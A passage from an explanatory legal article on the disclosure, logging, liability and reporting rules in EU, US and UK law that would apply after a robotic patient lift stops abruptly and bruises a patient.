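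Other requirements would help a technician more directly. Automated machines must have a connection for diagnostic equipment. They must be able to identify their safety software at any time, and must collect evidence of any change to the software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not. If somebody had changed the minimum distance from 0.5 m to 3 m, the machine should have a record of it.

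The regulation comes closest to requiring an explanation in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must tell operators about its planned actions in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". This covers a warning before the lift stops but not an explanation afterwards, and the machine has to inform only the operator, not the person in the sling.

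The regulation also requires an emergency stop to halt the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and protective devices must not create any additional hazard. A scanner that protects the nurse by stopping the robot so suddenly that the patient slips seems to break the second rule. The manufacturer must also list the remaining risks in the instructions. If its engineers know that a sudden stop can make a patient slip, the hospital should be able to read that in the manual.

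### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act applies only to systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which probably excludes a controller that compares two numbers. A neural network that detects people so that the arm can stop would meet this definition, and would also be a "safety component" because its purpose is to prevent injuries.

That alone doesn't make the network high-risk. For AI in regulated products, the Act also requires that the product be one an outside body must assess before it goes on sale. Ordinary patient hoists are in the lowest-risk class of medical device, which generally doesn't need this assessment. The lift could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, unless its new functions moved it into a higher class.

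If the lift did count as high-risk, four groups of duties would matter most:

- **Logging:** According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor the system's operation.
- **Storage:** Article 19, also reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the manufacturer to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the hospital, which must also report serious incidents immediately.
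- **Instructions:** The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that help the hospital to interpret the system's output and, where relevant, to collect and read its logs.
- **Human oversight:** Article 14, in a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires that people can override the system or stop it "in a safe state". A patient hanging in a sling is not obviously in one.

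None of these duties specifies that the log must contain the reason for an action. Article 12 lists minimum contents, such as the times of use and who verified the result, for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, but not for robots.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and AI work together, such as confusion about who is supervising. The lift's log could record all three and still not show that the operator thought the nurse was watching the sling.

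The Omnibus exempted robots that are machines but not medical devices, such as warehouse arms, from most of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should then need only one assessment instead of two, and that the high-risk requirements move into the Machinery Regulation. The European Union has listed the AI Act articles that the new requirements must reflect, including those on logging, instructions and oversight. The list omits Article 26, so it doesn't oblige an employer with a robot arm to keep the arm's logs for six months.

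A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the rules start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Does the right to an explanation reach the patient?

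The AI Act's "right to explanation" would not help the bruised patient. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits the right to decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. For example, if a bank turned someone down based on an AI credit score, that person could ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were.

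The lift fails this test because moving patients is not an Annex III use. The hospital also made no decision based on the robot's output, since the robot just stopped. A patient whom an emergency department's AI triage system had placed at the back of the queue would have a much better case, because Annex III includes emergency triage.

AlgoSoc points out that Article 86 also doesn't apply where the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives a right to an explanation. That right covers decisions made by automated processing of personal data. It fits the lift badly because the robot stopped in response to the nurse's distance, not anything about the patient. The GDPR's right of access is more useful. If the log holds the patient's weight and the time of her lift, and the hospital can link them to her, she can ask for a copy. She would learn that the robot was carrying 62 kg at 10:42,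 though not necessarily why it stopped.

### What a court can order the manufacturer to disclose

The patient's best chance of seeing the full record is to sue the manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's Product Liability Directive, requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Products now expressly include software, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

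Countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. If the hospital's lift went on sale before that date, the 1985 directive applies, which also imposes liability without fault but doesn't require manufacturers to disclose evidence.

Under the new directive, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer can't refuse on the grounds that the evidence contains trade secrets, but the court can keep them confidential. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. For the lift, the patient could get a readable account of the log instead of a file of codes, which is more than Article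 86 would give her.

She still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

1. The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
2. The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
3. An obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use.

The second could decide the case. If the patient shows that the automatic stop created an additional hazard, contrary to the Machinery Regulation, she doesn't have to prove separately that the lift was defective. If a slip is typical of such a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused her slip.

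A further presumption applies when the technology is so complex that, even with the disclosed evidence, the patient faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link. She must still show that what she can't prove is likely. Suppose the lift runs on a learned policy and no expert can tell from the log why it stopped. If she shows that it has stopped abruptly with several other patients, the court could presume a defect. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by replaying the stop and showing that a brake damaged by the hospital caused it.

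She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and whom to hold liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires the decision record to be kept for only one year. A manufacturer that lawfully deleted the record after 13 months, or never recorded the reasons, may have nothing to disclose, and it is doubtful whether a court could treat that as a refusal. She would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, so her lawyer should ask the manufacturer as soon as possible to preserve the record.

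### Reporting injuries in the United States

American law concentrates on reporting injuries to the regulator. Under the Food and Drug Administration's medical device reporting rules, a hospital must report within ten working days if a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The hospital reports deaths to both the agency and the manufacturer, but normally reports serious injuries only to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report to the agency, or five working days if the danger requires urgent action.

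A bruised arm would not normally count as a serious injury, which is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause a serious injury if it happened again, but the manufacturer could argue that there was no malfunction because the lift stopped as its engineers intended. If the patient had fallen and broken her hip, the hospital would have to report the injury even though nothing had failed, because the rules include inadequate design as a possible cause.

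The rules don't require the report to contain the robot's reasons. In 2024, the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts published nonbinding principles on the transparency of medical devices that use machine learning. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's purpose, performance, limitations and, where available, its logic. A patient who sues can usually demand the log when the two sides exchange evidence before trial.

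### Telling the patient in the United Kingdom

In England, hospitals have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients about certain incidents in which care has harmed them. They must do this in person as soon as reasonably practicable. They must give a true account of everything they know at the time, say what further enquiries they will make, apologise, and follow up with a written account. Scotland and Wales have their own versions of the duty.

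For a National Health Service hospital, the English duty begins at moderate harm, which includes significant injuries that need extra treatment. A simple bruise would probably not meet this threshold, but the duty would probably apply if an X-ray showed that the arm was broken. Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty to be open with patients when something goes wrong, even when the harm is less serious, so the patient should hear about the stop either way.

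The duty covers what the hospital knows, not what the manufacturer knows. If nobody at the hospital can read the log, staff may honestly be able to say only that the lift stopped and that the hospital is asking why.

Northern Ireland is a special case because some EU product law still applies there. The Northern Ireland Assembly notes that the AI Act does not, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026) confirms that the Machinery Regulation is on the list of EU laws covered by the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement on trade. When the EU adds its AI requirements to that regulation, they could also apply in Northern Ireland.

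### Who could demand what after the lift

Suppose the manufacturer sells the lift to an EU hospital in March 2027, and the patient is bruised in April. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't yet apply.

| Who asks | What they can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National safety authority | The software log, any required decision record, and the source code if it is needed to check compliance | It must give reasons for its request |
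| Hospital | Instructions, including the remaining risks | No right to the decision record |
| Technician | The software version and a diagnostic connection | No list of the data the connection must provide |
| Patient, before suing | A copy of her personal data | It may not include the reason for the stop |
| Patient, in court | Relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds | Her claim must be plausible |

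Before the patient sues, nobody has to tell her that the robot had no rule to protect her, unless national law gives her further rights. The safety authority could learn this within weeks from documents she has no right to see.

### Where intent matters

To win compensation from the manufacturer, the patient doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hurt her or was careless. If a strap breaks because of a hidden manufacturing flaw, the manufacturer is liable even if its inspections were faultless. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the scientific knowledge of the time, or that the flaw probably arose after the sale. The second defence fails if the flaw comes from software that the manufacturer still controls or from a missing safety update.

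The manufacturer also remains fully liable to the patient if an attacker exploits poor security to change the minimum distance, or if an operator deliberately steps towards a lift whose sudden stop is a defect. Only the patient's own fault, or that of somebody she is responsible for, can reduce what the manufacturer owes her.

If she sues the hospital instead, the directive leaves the claim to national law, and she would usually have to show that the staff or managers failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring earlier reports of slips. Intent matters most in criminal law. A prosecutor who accuses the operator of stepping forward on purpose would have to prove intent, which the robot's log can't show.
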